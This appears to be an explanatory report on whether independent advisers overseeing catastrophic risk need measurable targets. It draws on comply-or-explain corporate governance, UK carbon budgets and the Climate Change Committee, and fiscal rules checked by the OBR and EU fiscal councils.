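# Measurable targets and independent oversight of catastrophic risk

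## Why an independent adviser might need a measurable target

An independent statutory adviser is a body that a parliament sets up by law, outside the control of ministers, to assess a government's work and recommend changes. Examples include the UK's Climate Change Committee and the fiscal councils that check government budgets across Europe. These bodies do not decide policy and usually cannot make a government act, so their influence depends on what they publish and how other people use it.

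The Climate Change Committee compares emissions with carbon budgets, which are legal limits on what the UK may emit over five years, and fiscal councils compare public borrowing with fiscal rules. Such a numerical limit is an anchor, an agreed benchmark against which an adviser can show whether a government is on course. The shortfall is the gap between the anchor and what the government has delivered or credibly planned. An anchor is much less obvious for a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence. Anyone who proposes a UK body to advise on extreme risks therefore has to ask how much of the existing advisers' influence comes from their independence and how much from having an anchor.

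### From a number to an answer

The case for an anchor is a chain with five links:

1. A government adopts an anchor.
2. An adviser measures the shortfall.
3. The adviser publishes it.
4. The government has to answer, either by closing the gap or by giving its reasons.
5. Parliament, the press, the courts or financial markets judge the answer.

Without a measurable target, an adviser can still publish an opinion, and a law can still oblige ministers to reply to it. But the adviser can only call preparations poor, and cannot show how far they fall short or how much of the gap last year's spending closed. If a minister replies that the government takes resilience seriously and is investing in it, a member of parliament or a judge has no target to check that claim against.

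If the government has adopted the target, the adviser can measure ministers against their own commitment. Ministers can dispute a target that the adviser chose alone, and never address how far they are from meeting it.

*Government resilience* (2023), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, examined preparations for droughts, heatwaves, storms and surface water flooding. For all of these except drought, the government had not specified what level of preparedness it wanted or how much risk it would accept. The auditors concluded that ministers could not make informed trade-offs between long-term and short-term priorities, and that neither the government nor anyone outside it could easily track progress. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, covered a warning that the government had set no targets for heatwaves, storms and flooding. The absence of a target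 can therefore itself become a public finding, but it is the same finding every year, whereas an adviser with a target to measure against can report a new shortfall each year.

Secrecy can break the third link whether or not a number exists. The UK government ranks the gravest dangers to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. A House of Lords select committee read one version and concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that much of the content did not need to be secret. The chair of a group of public bodies that checks the natural hazards in the assessment told the committee that some of those bodies lacked the clearance to review all of it. An adviser on biological weapons could have an excellent measure of the shortfall but not be allowed to publish it.

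No single author seems to have made this whole argument about catastrophic risk, so one has to assemble it from what auditors, climate advisers and company regulators have said about narrower questions.

### Comply or explain

The fourth link, "comply or explain", is a duty to follow a recommendation or standard, or to state publicly why not. In the UK it goes back to the Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992). The Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession had set up the committee in May 1991 because they worried about low confidence in company accounts and auditors. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies then kept the subject in the news.

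The committee wrote a code of 19 short paragraphs on how boards should run themselves. It recommended that every listed company state in its annual report whether it complied, and identify and explain any point on which it did not. The Stock Exchange would enforce the duty to make this statement, by public censure if necessary, but would not enforce the code itself. Shareholders, above all the large institutions, would judge the reasons companies gave. These institutions now had what the committee called "a ready-made agenda" for their dealings with boards, and the committee expected the press to help.

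Very little of that code is numerical. The committee wanted auditors to check a company's statement only where compliance could be "objectively verified", and it listed 11 of the 19 paragraphs as meeting that test. Only two of the 11 contain a number: directors' contracts should not run beyond three years without shareholders' approval, and an audit committee should have at least three non-executive members. The others are mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the board has a formal list of decisions that it reserves for itself. The eight paragraphs that auditors did not need to check include one on having non-executive directors of "sufficient calibre" to carry weight.

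The committee also set no target for the number of frauds or collapses, although these worried its sponsors. Its members believed that a code would have drawn earlier attention to some of the recent failures, and they accepted that no system of control could eliminate fraud without crippling companies. Comply or explain began as a response to rare and damaging events, and it worked through arrangements that an outsider could check. So the benchmark in the argument about anchors has to be checkable, but it need not be a quantity of harm.

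The current version, the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), contains both checkable and vague standards. Under it, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executive directors, and the chair should not stay beyond nine years. The board should also "assess and monitor culture". A company whose chair is in a tenth year has clearly departed from the code and owes its shareholders an explanation, but a company is unlikely to admit that it failed to monitor its culture.

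Definite provisions also make it easier to detect undisclosed departures. The Financial Reporting Council's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance although the regulator's reviewers found clear departures that the companies had not disclosed. Under the same guidance, a good explanation describes the background, gives a convincing rationale, considers the risks and how the company will reduce them, states whether and when the company intends to comply, and is understandable and persuasive. Explanations often fall short of this. Some companies whose chair was not independent on appointment wrote little more than that the board continued to support the chair. A shareholder can see that this is inadequate because the provision makes clear what the company needed to explain. However, the Financial Reporting Council's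 *FRC Annual Review highlights the value of meaningful explanations* (2025), which covers 100 listed companies, found that those departing from the code increasingly gave clear and specific reasons.

The device is weaker when applied to governments than to companies. Under the 2024 code, shareholders vote on every director every year, and if 20 per cent or more of votes go against the board on any resolution, the company must say how it will find out why. Voters judge a government only every few years, and on everything at once. A weak explanation about flood defences or vaccine stocks is unlikely to decide an election, so the device depends more on whether journalists, legislators and courts can easily spot the weakness.

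### Why rare disasters resist outcome targets

The most natural choice is an outcome target, a target for the result itself, such as tonnes emitted or deaths. This works for emissions because they occur every year and can be added up. But a catastrophe that strikes once in several centuries causes no deaths in almost every year, however well or badly the government manages the risk.

The "rule of three" gives an estimate of how large a risk could still be when no adverse event has been observed. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations.

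The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* in every year and the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true annual probability is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The number of event-free years required is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. That is about 300 years for an annual probability of 1% (the exact formula gives 299) and about 3,000 years for 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible for pandemics or weapons over three centuries.

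A single five-year term is too short for the shortcut, but by the exact formula, five years without a disaster are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an annual probability as high as 45%. If two governments each inherit a 1% annual risk, and one does nothing while the other halves it, the first has a 95.1% chance of leaving office without a disaster and the second has a 97.5% chance. Voters will almost certainly see the same outcome in both cases, and if they do see a disaster, it might easily happen under the government that reduced the risk.

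Success against a catastrophic risk is invisible, and preparations are usually tested after the people responsible for them have left their posts. The House of Lords committee found that the government has a "traditional disincentive" to spend against possible risks, especially improbable ones with severe effects, even though prevention costs much less than response. Jim Hall, a professor of climate and environmental risks at Oxford, told the committee that resilience is easy to forget outside an emergency. For example, no solar storm comparable to the largest on record, in 1859, has hit the Earth in living memory, so a minister who had paid to protect the electricity grid against one would have no visible result so far.

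The probability can still be estimated. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues on statistical grounds for using all the available information about an event that has not yet happened, expressed as a prior probability, rather than only the record of zeros. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For a disaster, the other information might include near misses, failure rates of components or evidence from similar hazards. This approach gives an estimate long before 300 years have passed, but the estimate depends on a model, which a government that dislikes the result can attack. The criticism would sometimes be justified. The House of Lords committee recalled that before COVID-19 the government itself had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

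### Five kinds of yardstick

An adviser who cannot usefully count disasters can instead use one of five main kinds of measure. A household worried about fire could use any of them.

| Yardstick | What it sets | Example for a fire at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome target | The result itself | No fire damage or burns this year |
| Risk target | A limit on the estimated probability, or probability and severity, of a harmful event | A chance of a serious fire below 1 in 1,000 a year |
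| Capability target | What a system can do when tested | Everyone out of the house within two minutes of a night-time alarm |
| Input target | The resources committed | £150 spent on alarms and extinguishers |
| Process standard | A step to carry out, whatever its result | A test of the alarm on the first of each month |

The outcome target is nearly useless here, since most careless households also get through the year without a fire. The risk target covers what matters, but somebody has to estimate the probability, and the family cannot check that estimate by looking. The family can run a drill and get a result tonight, but it tests only their escape, not the wiring. Spending is easy to audit from the receipts, although they don't show whether the alarm was installed. A household can meet the monthly test target by pressing the button and recording the result, even if the alarm makes no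 sound.

The capability, input and process yardsticks are all proxies for safety, which people cannot measure directly. Each needs an argument that doing well on it lowers the danger, and an adviser has to be able to defend that argument in public.

The UK government already uses capability benchmarks of a sort. According to the National Audit Office, the Cabinet Office condenses the common consequences of national risks, such as casualties or disruption to infrastructure, into 25 planning assumptions, which set the general capabilities the country should have. Departments also write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version of it, to plan against. Storm Arwen in November 2021 went beyond those scenarios. Its wind came from the north, which is unusual, and did more damage than the same gusts from the south-west would have done. More customers called for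 help than planners had assumed, so an organisation could have prepared exactly as the plan required and still had too few people to answer the phones.

### Three positions on whether the number matters

One view is that a measurable target is necessary. Advisers on climate adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming) come closest to holding it. The Climate Change Committee argued in its *Independent Assessment of the Third National Adaptation Programme* (2024) that a vision of a well-adapted country needs clear outcomes and a programme with measurable goals before anyone can act on it. The chair of its adaptation committee, Baroness Brown, pressed the government for measurable objectives in an October 2025 letter, covered in Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025). The committee has asked the same of Scotland, and ClimateXChange's *International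 review of setting and monitoring climate change adaptation targets* (2026) gives its reasons, the first of which is stronger accountability. This testimony is useful because it comes from people who do the job and feel the lack of a target, but a target would also strengthen their own position. They argue only that a target would help, not that oversight fails without one.

Others would say the institution matters more. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova and colleagues, 2018) studied the Climate Change Committee and concluded that an effective adviser needs a clear statutory mandate, strong leadership, adequate resources and sufficient powers to hold the government to account. A numerical target is not among those conditions, although the committee had one. This view leads easily to the second position, that specific recommendations and a duty to reply are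 enough. Anyone can check whether a government has followed the advice "Publish a plan for hospital evacuation by June" without a target for deaths. But a government can accept each recommendation and still make no progress. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that the UK accepted individual recommendations on adaptation while reports found inadequate progress and even some movement backwards. This is only limited evidence against the second position, since a shortage of money or of ministerial interest could produce the same record.

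The third position is that numbers distort and can do harm. It is usually stated as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A government with a target for the size of its mask stockpile might buy the cheapest masks and let them expire. The Cadbury Committee had a similar worry when it chose a voluntary code over legislation. It thought a statutory minimum would carry a greater risk that boards complied with the letter of the rules and missed their spirit. More than thirty years later, the Financial Reporting Council complains that companies striving to declare strict compliance often produce boilerplate, and it regards a reasoned departure as better evidence of good governance than ticking boxes. This evidence gives the position only partial support, because it concerns companies and not governments facing disasters. It also suggests that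 the problem isn't limited to numbers, since most of the provisions in these codes are not numerical and companies game them anyway. An adviser who gave up the number but kept some other checkable standard would probably face the same problem.

If a number is necessary, an adviser without one should do visibly worse than a similar adviser who has one, even where both can demand a reply. If recommendations and replies are enough, the difference should be small. The Climate Change Committee comes closest to a fair test, because the same body has advised on emissions, where there is a legal limit, and on adaptation, where there is none. Evidence for the third position would be a government that met its target while the danger the target was meant to measure stayed the same or grew.

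## UK carbon budgets and the Climate Change Committee

The UK has set seven carbon budgets since 2008, each with a lower limit on net greenhouse gas emissions than the one before. The limits in the table come from the government's guidance *Carbon Budgets*. For periods that have not ended, the last column compares the limit with the emissions expected under the government's current plan, using figures from the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Mt stands for million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

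| Budget | Years | Limit (Mt) | Approximate cut from 1990 | Result or projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | 23% | Met, 36 Mt below the limit |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | 30% | Met, 384 Mt below |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | 38% | Met, 391 Mt below |
| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | 51% | Projected 162 Mt below |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | 57% | Projected 321 Mt below |
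| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | 76% | Projected 2 Mt below |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | 87% | No plan published yet |

### What the limit measures

Every budget uses the same unit. Statisticians convert methane, nitrous oxide and the other gases covered by the law into the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would cause about the same warming, usually over a century, so that emissions from cattle and cars can be added together. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers must give Parliament each year's figures, and the methods used, by 31 March two years later. Provisional estimates come out much sooner.

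Ministers must set each budget by 30 June of the twelfth year before it starts, so the budget for 2038–42 was due in June 2026. They must also set it with a view to reaching net zero in 2050, when net emissions must be at least 100% below their 1990 level. A five-year total evens out the effects of cold winters and power station breakdowns, which could push a single year's emissions over an annual limit. The Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework* records that Scotland replaced its annual targets with five-year budgets from 2026.

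A limit in tonnes makes sense because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. A tonne therefore has about the same effect whoever emits it and whenever they do. If the Sixth Carbon Budget's 965 million tonnes were all CO2, they would warm the planet by about 0.0004°C on that estimate.

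The UK's share of the world's remaining emissions is a political choice that physics cannot settle. The danger the UK faces depends mostly on what other countries emit, so a UK carbon budget does not measure it. Emissions are also only a proxy for the harm that people worry about, though an unusually good one, because scientists know roughly how much warming a tonne causes.

A target in tonnes can also be divided among sectors. In the government's plan, surface transport falls from 105 Mt in 2025 to an average of 44 Mt a year in 2033–37, buildings from 76 to 52, and electricity supply from 30 to 3. Electricity has provided 47% of the cuts since 2008 but will provide only about 3% of those planned for 2031–37. Ministers will therefore soon be unable to rely on wind farms to make up for slow progress on home heating.

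### The duties in the Act

The cycle starts when the committee advises on the level of a new budget. The minister must take this advice into account, and if the government chooses a different level, the Act requires it to publish its reasons when it lays the order before Parliament. Both Houses then vote on the order. Ministers set the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Carbon Budgets at the level the committee had advised.

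The government must then prepare policies that the minister considers will meet the budgets, and publish them as soon as is reasonably practicable. The current set is the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan of October 2025, which runs to 2037. The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the Act gives the government until 15 October to answer the points it raises. The committee laid its 2025 report before Parliament on 25 June, but the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) has a printing date of 29 October, two weeks after the deadline.

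After a budget period ends, the minister must state the final total. If it is over the limit, the minister must also explain why and publish proposals to make up the excess in later periods. This is stricter than a "comply or explain" rule, because ministers have a duty to stay within the budget, and explaining a miss does not release them from it. But the Act sets no fine for missing a budget, so the main consequences are an explanation and another plan.

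Once the deadline for setting a carbon budget has passed, ministers can amend the budget only if circumstances have changed significantly. They also need the committee's published advice and a vote in Parliament.

### From a distant limit to a present shortfall

The Sixth Carbon Budget allows emissions of 965 Mt over 2033–37, or 193 Mt a year. By the government's own figures, its plan comes to 963 Mt, 2 Mt under the budget.

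The Climate Change Committee checks whether the policies behind that projection are likely to work. To meet the budget, annual emissions would have to fall 264 Mt below a baseline without those policies. The committee grades each policy on its funding, timetable and progress so far. Plans that it considers credible, or subject to only some risks, would cut 163 Mt a year, about three-fifths of what the budget requires. The other 101 Mt depends on plans that it considers insufficient or subject to significant risks.

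Over five years that is about 500 Mt, more than half the budget. The UK would overshoot by this amount if all the risky plans failed, but some will succeed, so it is not a forecast.

A budget that starts in 2033 is still easy to put off, so the committee gives more prominence to 2030. The UK pledged under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, to cut emissions to at least 68% below their 1990 level by that year. Emissions would have to fall to 291 Mt, which is 157 Mt below the baseline. The committee divides the required cut as follows (the shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding):

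| Committee's grade | Share of the required cut | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible plans | 44% | Most of the continued growth in renewable power and electric cars |
| Some risks | 15% | Cleaner heavy goods vehicles, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Low-carbon heating in homes beyond existing grants |
| Insufficient plans | 4% | Heating in public buildings, much of industrial electrification |
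| Missing from the government's plan | 17% | Nothing proposed |

Plans with one of the two best grades would bring emissions down to 356 Mt, which leaves a shortfall of 64 Mt after rounding. The government's plan does not cover 26 Mt of that, a figure anyone can find by subtraction. The plan does include cuts for the other 38 Mt or so, but the committee doubts that they will happen. More than half of the shortfall therefore depends on expert judgement. The committee splits some policies into parts with different grades. A minister can dispute those grades, but has to do so policy by policy.

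The committee also calculates how fast emissions must fall to meet the target. Excluding aviation and shipping, they fell by an average of 13.9 Mt a year over 2022–25 and need to fall by 22.5 Mt a year until 2030. The committee also gives figures for individual technologies, which an MP could raise as soon as they are published. Heat pump installations in existing homes grew by 56% in 2024 and by 7% in 2025, to about 52,000. The government expects around 250,000 a year by 2030, but the committee thinks even this would be too few to deliver the cuts in the government's plan.

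### What the total leaves out

The UK can be on course to meet its legal limits on emissions without being on course for net zero. Parliament approved the Fourth and Fifth Carbon Budgets before it adopted the net zero target, and they are now too loose. The committee finds credible plans for all the cuts that the Fifth requires, but says the country has to cut emissions considerably further.

The loose budgets matter more because the Act lets ministers carry any part of a surplus into the next period. It also lets them borrow up to 1% of the next budget. If emissions in the Fifth Carbon Budget period are 321 Mt below the limit, as projected, a minister could carry the full surplus forward and raise the Sixth Carbon Budget by a third, from 965 to 1,286 Mt. The minister would have to obtain and consider the committee's advice, but would not have to follow it.

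The Act covers only emissions from sources in the UK, so emissions from making imported goods do not count. This makes the fall in UK emissions in 2025 harder to interpret. Industry accounted for 5.4 Mt of the 7.3 Mt fall, including 3.2 Mt from iron and steel, after the blast furnaces at Port Talbot in Wales closed in late 2024. An electric furnace should replace them by late 2027. If British firms buy foreign steel in the meantime, the emissions from making it count towards another country's total.

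A fall in emissions counts in full towards a carbon budget, even if it results from luck rather than policy. Emissions from buildings fell by 1.2 Mt in 2025 although the winter months were colder than the year before, and the committee suspects that high energy prices led people to heat their homes less. Heat pumps fitted in existing homes saved only about 0.1 Mt more than the year before. If prices fall, those emissions will probably come back. A recession can also cut emissions temporarily, as the pandemic did. The committee partly accounts for this by adjusting for temperature and by tracking indicators such as vehicle sales, which are a better guide to future emissions than one year's total.

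Statisticians also revise the emissions accounts. In recent years, provisional and final totals for the same year have differed by up to 2%, while the projected margin on the Sixth Carbon Budget is 0.2%. One revision lowered the estimate of 1990 emissions, and that alone moved the government's plan from meeting the UK's 2035 pledge to narrowly missing it.

These are weaknesses, but most of them are visible because the UK's emissions accounts can be examined. The committee can report the emissions cuts from a steelworks closure separately from those due to a switch to electric cars. Imports are a more serious problem, because a government can lower the UK's reported emissions by losing industry while global emissions stay the same.

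### How much of the influence comes from the number

In a 2018 study, Averchenkova and colleagues credited the committee's mandate, leadership, resources and powers, but they could not easily separate the effects of these from those of the carbon budgets, because the same Act created them all. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan later studied parliamentary debates and found that politicians treat the committee as a trusted source of information. This is evidence for the value of expertise, although much of the information politicians trust is about targets.

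The October 2025 plan offers a better test. The law required it to meet the carbon budgets but not the 2030 pledge. Both targets are precise, and the same committee reports on both to the same ministers. The plan meets the Sixth Carbon Budget with 2 Mt to spare but misses the 2030 pledge by three percentage points, although the government says it is committed to delivering the pledge. A precise target and an independent adviser were evidently not enough to produce a plan that met the target, and the legal duty seems to have made the difference.

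Planners have less room for optimism about 2030 than about later dates, because it is close. For 2033–37 the government relies on a rapid expansion of engineered removals, which are industrial methods of taking CO2 out of the air. They provide 17% of the planned cuts between 2031 and 2037, and the committee finds significant risks or insufficient plans for 94% of those removals. The duty may therefore have done more to produce a plan with sufficient projected cuts than to ensure that the cuts happen.

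Judges have given the duty some force. In 2022 the High Court found that the government's net zero strategy breached the Act, partly because officials had not told the minister how much individual policies would contribute. In 2024 it ruled against the replacement, which the minister had approved on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full. The government replaced that plan in October 2025. The numerical target helped make the duty enforceable, since a court can ask whether policies add up to 965 Mt.

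Neither explains why ministers follow some advice and ignore the rest. In 2026 the committee recorded good progress on its recommendations for expanding low-carbon electricity and none on replacing the scheme that paid for cleaner heating in public buildings, although the same carbon budgets apply to both. Cost and political appeal are more likely explanations, and a national limit on total emissions gives the committee little power over either.

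### The seventh budget and the calls for repeal

The Act passed in 2008 with "near-unanimous cross-party support", according to *Our work on the Climate Change Act* by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. It has since lost that support, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party wins a majority at the next general election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes the reasons she gave.

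A few months later, on 2 June, Ed Miliband (2026), as energy secretary, laid the draft order for the Seventh Carbon Budget before Parliament, at the 535 Mt that the committee had recommended. On 23 June the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 for an amendment regretting the order, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The stated grounds were higher energy prices, deindustrialisation and the shift of emissions to countries with dirtier energy. The amendment did not block the order, and the Commons approved it the next day by 329 votes to 93. All 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted were against it, while nobody from Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens or the Scottish and Welsh nationalist parties voted against it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Climate Change Committee laid its progress report on the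 same day.

The budget is now law. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion for 2 September by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie to bring in a bill to repeal the Act. Such motions allow a member to make a short speech in favour of a bill but rarely change the law, and Labour held 403 of the 650 seats in June. Repeal before the next election is therefore very unlikely, but the Act's survival after that depends on who wins.

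Energy bills and factory closures would be political issues even without a carbon budget, and the critics in the Lords objected mainly to costs, so the number does not fully explain the attack. But the Act gives opponents a vote every five years on the direction of climate policy as a whole, and a single law they can promise to repeal. An adviser who only made recommendations would give them much less to attack, but would probably be easier to ignore.

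When the committee reports a shortfall, it embarrasses a minister who accepts the target. The report would have much less effect on a government that had won an election campaigning against the target, because that government could respond each time that it no longer wanted to meet the target. But until Parliament repealed the Act, ministers would still have to produce policies that they believed would meet the budgets, and campaigners could take them to court if they did not.

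## Fiscal rules and fiscal councils

A fiscal rule is a numerical limit that a government sets on its own borrowing, debt or spending. Dozens of countries have a fiscal council to check the public finances. Because countries set up their councils at different times, economists can compare governments with and without one.

The UK's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), dates from 2010. It also writes the government's official forecasts. Among similar bodies abroad, only those in Belgium and the Netherlands do the same, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

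### The UK's rules and their headroom

The government chooses its own rules. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) contains three:

- The current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending, must be in surplus in 2029–30. The government can still borrow to invest.
- Debt must be falling as a share of the economy by the same year. The charter uses a measure of debt that subtracts financial assets, such as student loans.
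- Spending on most benefits other than the state pension must stay within a cap, plus a margin.

Headroom is the margin by which a forecast meets a fiscal rule. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, forecasts a current budget surplus of £14.5 billion in 2029–30. The rule requires a surplus above zero, so the whole surplus is headroom. It equals 0.4% of GDP, or about 1% of the revenue the government expects to collect that year.

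The chancellor sees the OBR's forecast long before the public does. On 18 September the OBR sent the chancellor a forecast that assumed no new policies and showed headroom of £12.5 billion. The Treasury then sent its proposed tax and spending measures, the OBR estimated their effects, and the headroom rose by £2 billion. A chancellor who discovers a shortfall at this stage has several weeks to remove it. The OBR therefore rarely has to announce a breach, and much of its influence comes before it publishes.

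In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made cuts of £14 billion to meet the fiscal rules, according to City AM's *OBR chair*. She had expanded the planned welfare cuts after the OBR forecast that her earlier proposals would save less than she thought, and she ended up with £9.9 billion of headroom, exactly as much as she had started with. Labour MPs objected so strongly that the government later dropped most of the welfare proposals. Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, denied that the forecast had forced the cuts. The Diss Express' *OBR boss denies forecast drove welfare cut proposals* quotes him telling MPs that, with about £10 billion of headroom, "they could have settled for five". The forecast clearly changed policy within weeks, but Reeves was also protecting a margin she had chosen herself.

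### How little it takes to remove the headroom

The OBR estimates how much the current budget would worsen if one assumption changed and everything else stayed the same. If the effects are proportional, dividing the headroom by each estimate gives the change in that assumption that would use up the headroom.

| Change in the forecast | Cost in 2029–30 | Change that removes £14.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
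| Slower growth in cash GDP from 2027–28 | £5 billion per 0.1 points a year | 0.3 points a year |
| Lower average tax take from 2027–28 | £35 billion per point | 0.4 points |
| Higher interest rates on government debt | £13 billion per point | 1.1 points |
| Higher inflation, through index-linked debt only | £9 billion per point | 1.6 points |

Changes of this size are common. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds ranged from about 4.5% to 5.5% between March and October 2026. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing three years ahead by an average of £18 billion from one forecast to the next, excluding the effect of new policies. The median gap between a three-year forecast and actual borrowing has been £34 billion since 2010.

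The OBR therefore puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56%. The government would need about £50 billion of headroom to raise it to 70%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, calculated that a chancellor with £10 billion of headroom would have only a one-in-five chance of meeting the rules at every forecast for three years without new tax rises or spending cuts.

The fiscal rule sets a precise target, and the OBR can calculate exactly how far its central forecast is from that target, but it cannot say whether the government will have a surplus in 2029–30. Politicians and newspapers tend to treat a forecast surplus of £5 billion as a pass and a forecast deficit of £5 billion as a failure, although the OBR's forecasts are hardly accurate enough to distinguish the two.

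The writer Dan Davies objects to this in *headroom on the headroom* (Davies, 2026). He argues that the rules make policy depend on forecast errors, which are random, and that investment suffers most because it is easier to cut than staff or running costs. He also says fiscal outcomes have been worse since 2010, and blames the OBR. His argument about forecast errors is consistent with the OBR's own figures. The record since 2010 is much weaker evidence, because the period includes a pandemic and two energy shocks.

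A government can reduce the swings by leaving more headroom, or by using existing headroom when the public finances worsen. In October 2026 the UK government used some of the £21.7 billion of headroom it had a year earlier to cover higher debt interest, explaining in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) that "this is what a buffer is for". The OBR also now assesses the rules once a year instead of twice, so chancellors have fewer occasions to react to small revisions.

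### Which UK duties are comply or explain

The charter contains several duties to explain, but only two of them clearly give ministers a choice between complying and explaining.

| Subject | What the government must do | Comply or explain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OBR forecasts | Use them as the official forecasts, or tell Parliament why it disagrees | Yes |
| Welfare cap | After a formal breach, propose measures to get back under the cap or justify the breach, before a Commons vote | Yes |
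| Current budget and debt rules | Meet them, and explain in the Budget, where necessary, how its policies are consistent with them | No |
| Suspending the rules | Ask the OBR to assess the shock, justify the suspension to Parliament and present a plan to return | Only in an emergency |
| Changing the rules | Give reasons and take a revised charter through Parliament | No, because the explanation comes with a new target |
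| OBR's annual report on long-term risks | Respond within a year | No, only a duty to reply |

The rule that dominates every Budget is not a comply-or-explain rule, because the charter has no procedure for a government whose plans miss the rule. This seldom matters, since chancellors nearly always either produce plans that meet the rule on paper or change it.

The welfare cap does have a procedure for breaches, and the government is on course to break the cap. The OBR forecasts comparable spending of £207.0 billion in 2029–30, above the limit of £204.2 billion including the margin. But no minister has to explain this yet, because a breach counts only at a formal assessment, at the first Budget after a general election. The incoming government also sets a new cap at that Budget, and the ministers who let spending rise may have left office. An adviser on extreme risks would face the same problem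 if ministers only had to explain themselves once per parliament.

### Duties to respond in the EU

After the debt crises that followed 2008, EU law required member states to have independent bodies monitor their national fiscal rules. Governments are now also expected to follow these bodies' assessments or explain publicly why they do not. Countries had until the end of 2025 to write the latest requirements into national law. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists 31 fiscal institutions and describes how governments responded to them shortly before that deadline.

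Practice differed even within Austria. The Fiscal Advisory Council checks compliance with the rules in advance and afterwards, and can recommend that the government start corrective measures. The government had committed to answering the council, and the Commission's staff describe its published answers as regular and meaningful. But in 2024 the official answer took more than two months, and the council reported that the answer attracted no meaningful media coverage. The government had made no such commitment to Austria's other institution, the research institute WIFO, and replied to it at its own discretion, but was legally required to use WIFO's economic forecasts.

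The Belgian government did not have to respond to the Federal Planning Bureau's assessments. It had to use the bureau's economic forecasts, but it could write its own budget forecasts without justifying any difference from the bureau's. In practice its forecasts stayed close to the bureau's, which were public and had become the usual reference point. Ministers may have found it embarrassing to depart from them, or the two sets of forecasts may have agreed mainly because both started from the same view of the economy. In Austria, the government had promised to reply to the fiscal council, but the council received little public attention.

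### Do councils improve forecasts and compliance?

The best evidence here comes from Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund. They compared forecasts and budgets across 27 EU countries, using regressions of this form:

*E*(i,t) = *μ*(i) + *δ*(t) + *α R*(i,t−1) + *β C*(i,t−1) + controls + *ε*(i,t)

Here *E* is the forecast error of country *i* in year *t*, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. *R* is an index of how strict the country's fiscal rules were in the previous year, and *C* is 1 if it had an active council and 0 if not. The term *μ* removes lasting differences between countries, such as a cautious political culture, and *δ* removes shocks that hit every country in the same year. The estimate of *β* therefore depends mainly on whether forecasts improved in countries that acquired a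 council, compared with other countries in the same period.

The researchers repeated the analysis for the size of the errors, regardless of direction, and for compliance. They measured compliance by the gap between a rule's limit and the actual figure, as a percentage of GDP. The table gives their baseline results in percentage points.

| What they measured | With a council | For each extra point of rule strictness |
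| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism of growth forecasts | −0.34 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Optimism of budget forecasts | −0.74 (not significant) | +0.30 (significant at 1%) |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 (not significant) | +0.12 (significant at 5%) |
| Size of errors in budget forecasts | −1.13 (significant at 10%) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Compliance with budget and spending rules | +1.06 (significant at 10%) | −0.31 (not significant) |

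The two statistically significant results for councils are large. The reduction in error, 1.13% of GDP, is about two-thirds of the average error in the sample. The improvement in compliance with budget balance rules is larger than the average amount by which countries missed them, 0.94% of GDP. But significance at the 10% level is a weak standard, and the study found no improvement in compliance with debt rules.

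Strict rules on their own were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts. The researchers suggest that strict rules give governments more reason to produce forecasts that appear to comply. When they accounted for this optimism, the link between councils and compliance was no longer significant. Councils may therefore improve compliance mostly by making it harder for governments to base budgets on overly optimistic forecasts.

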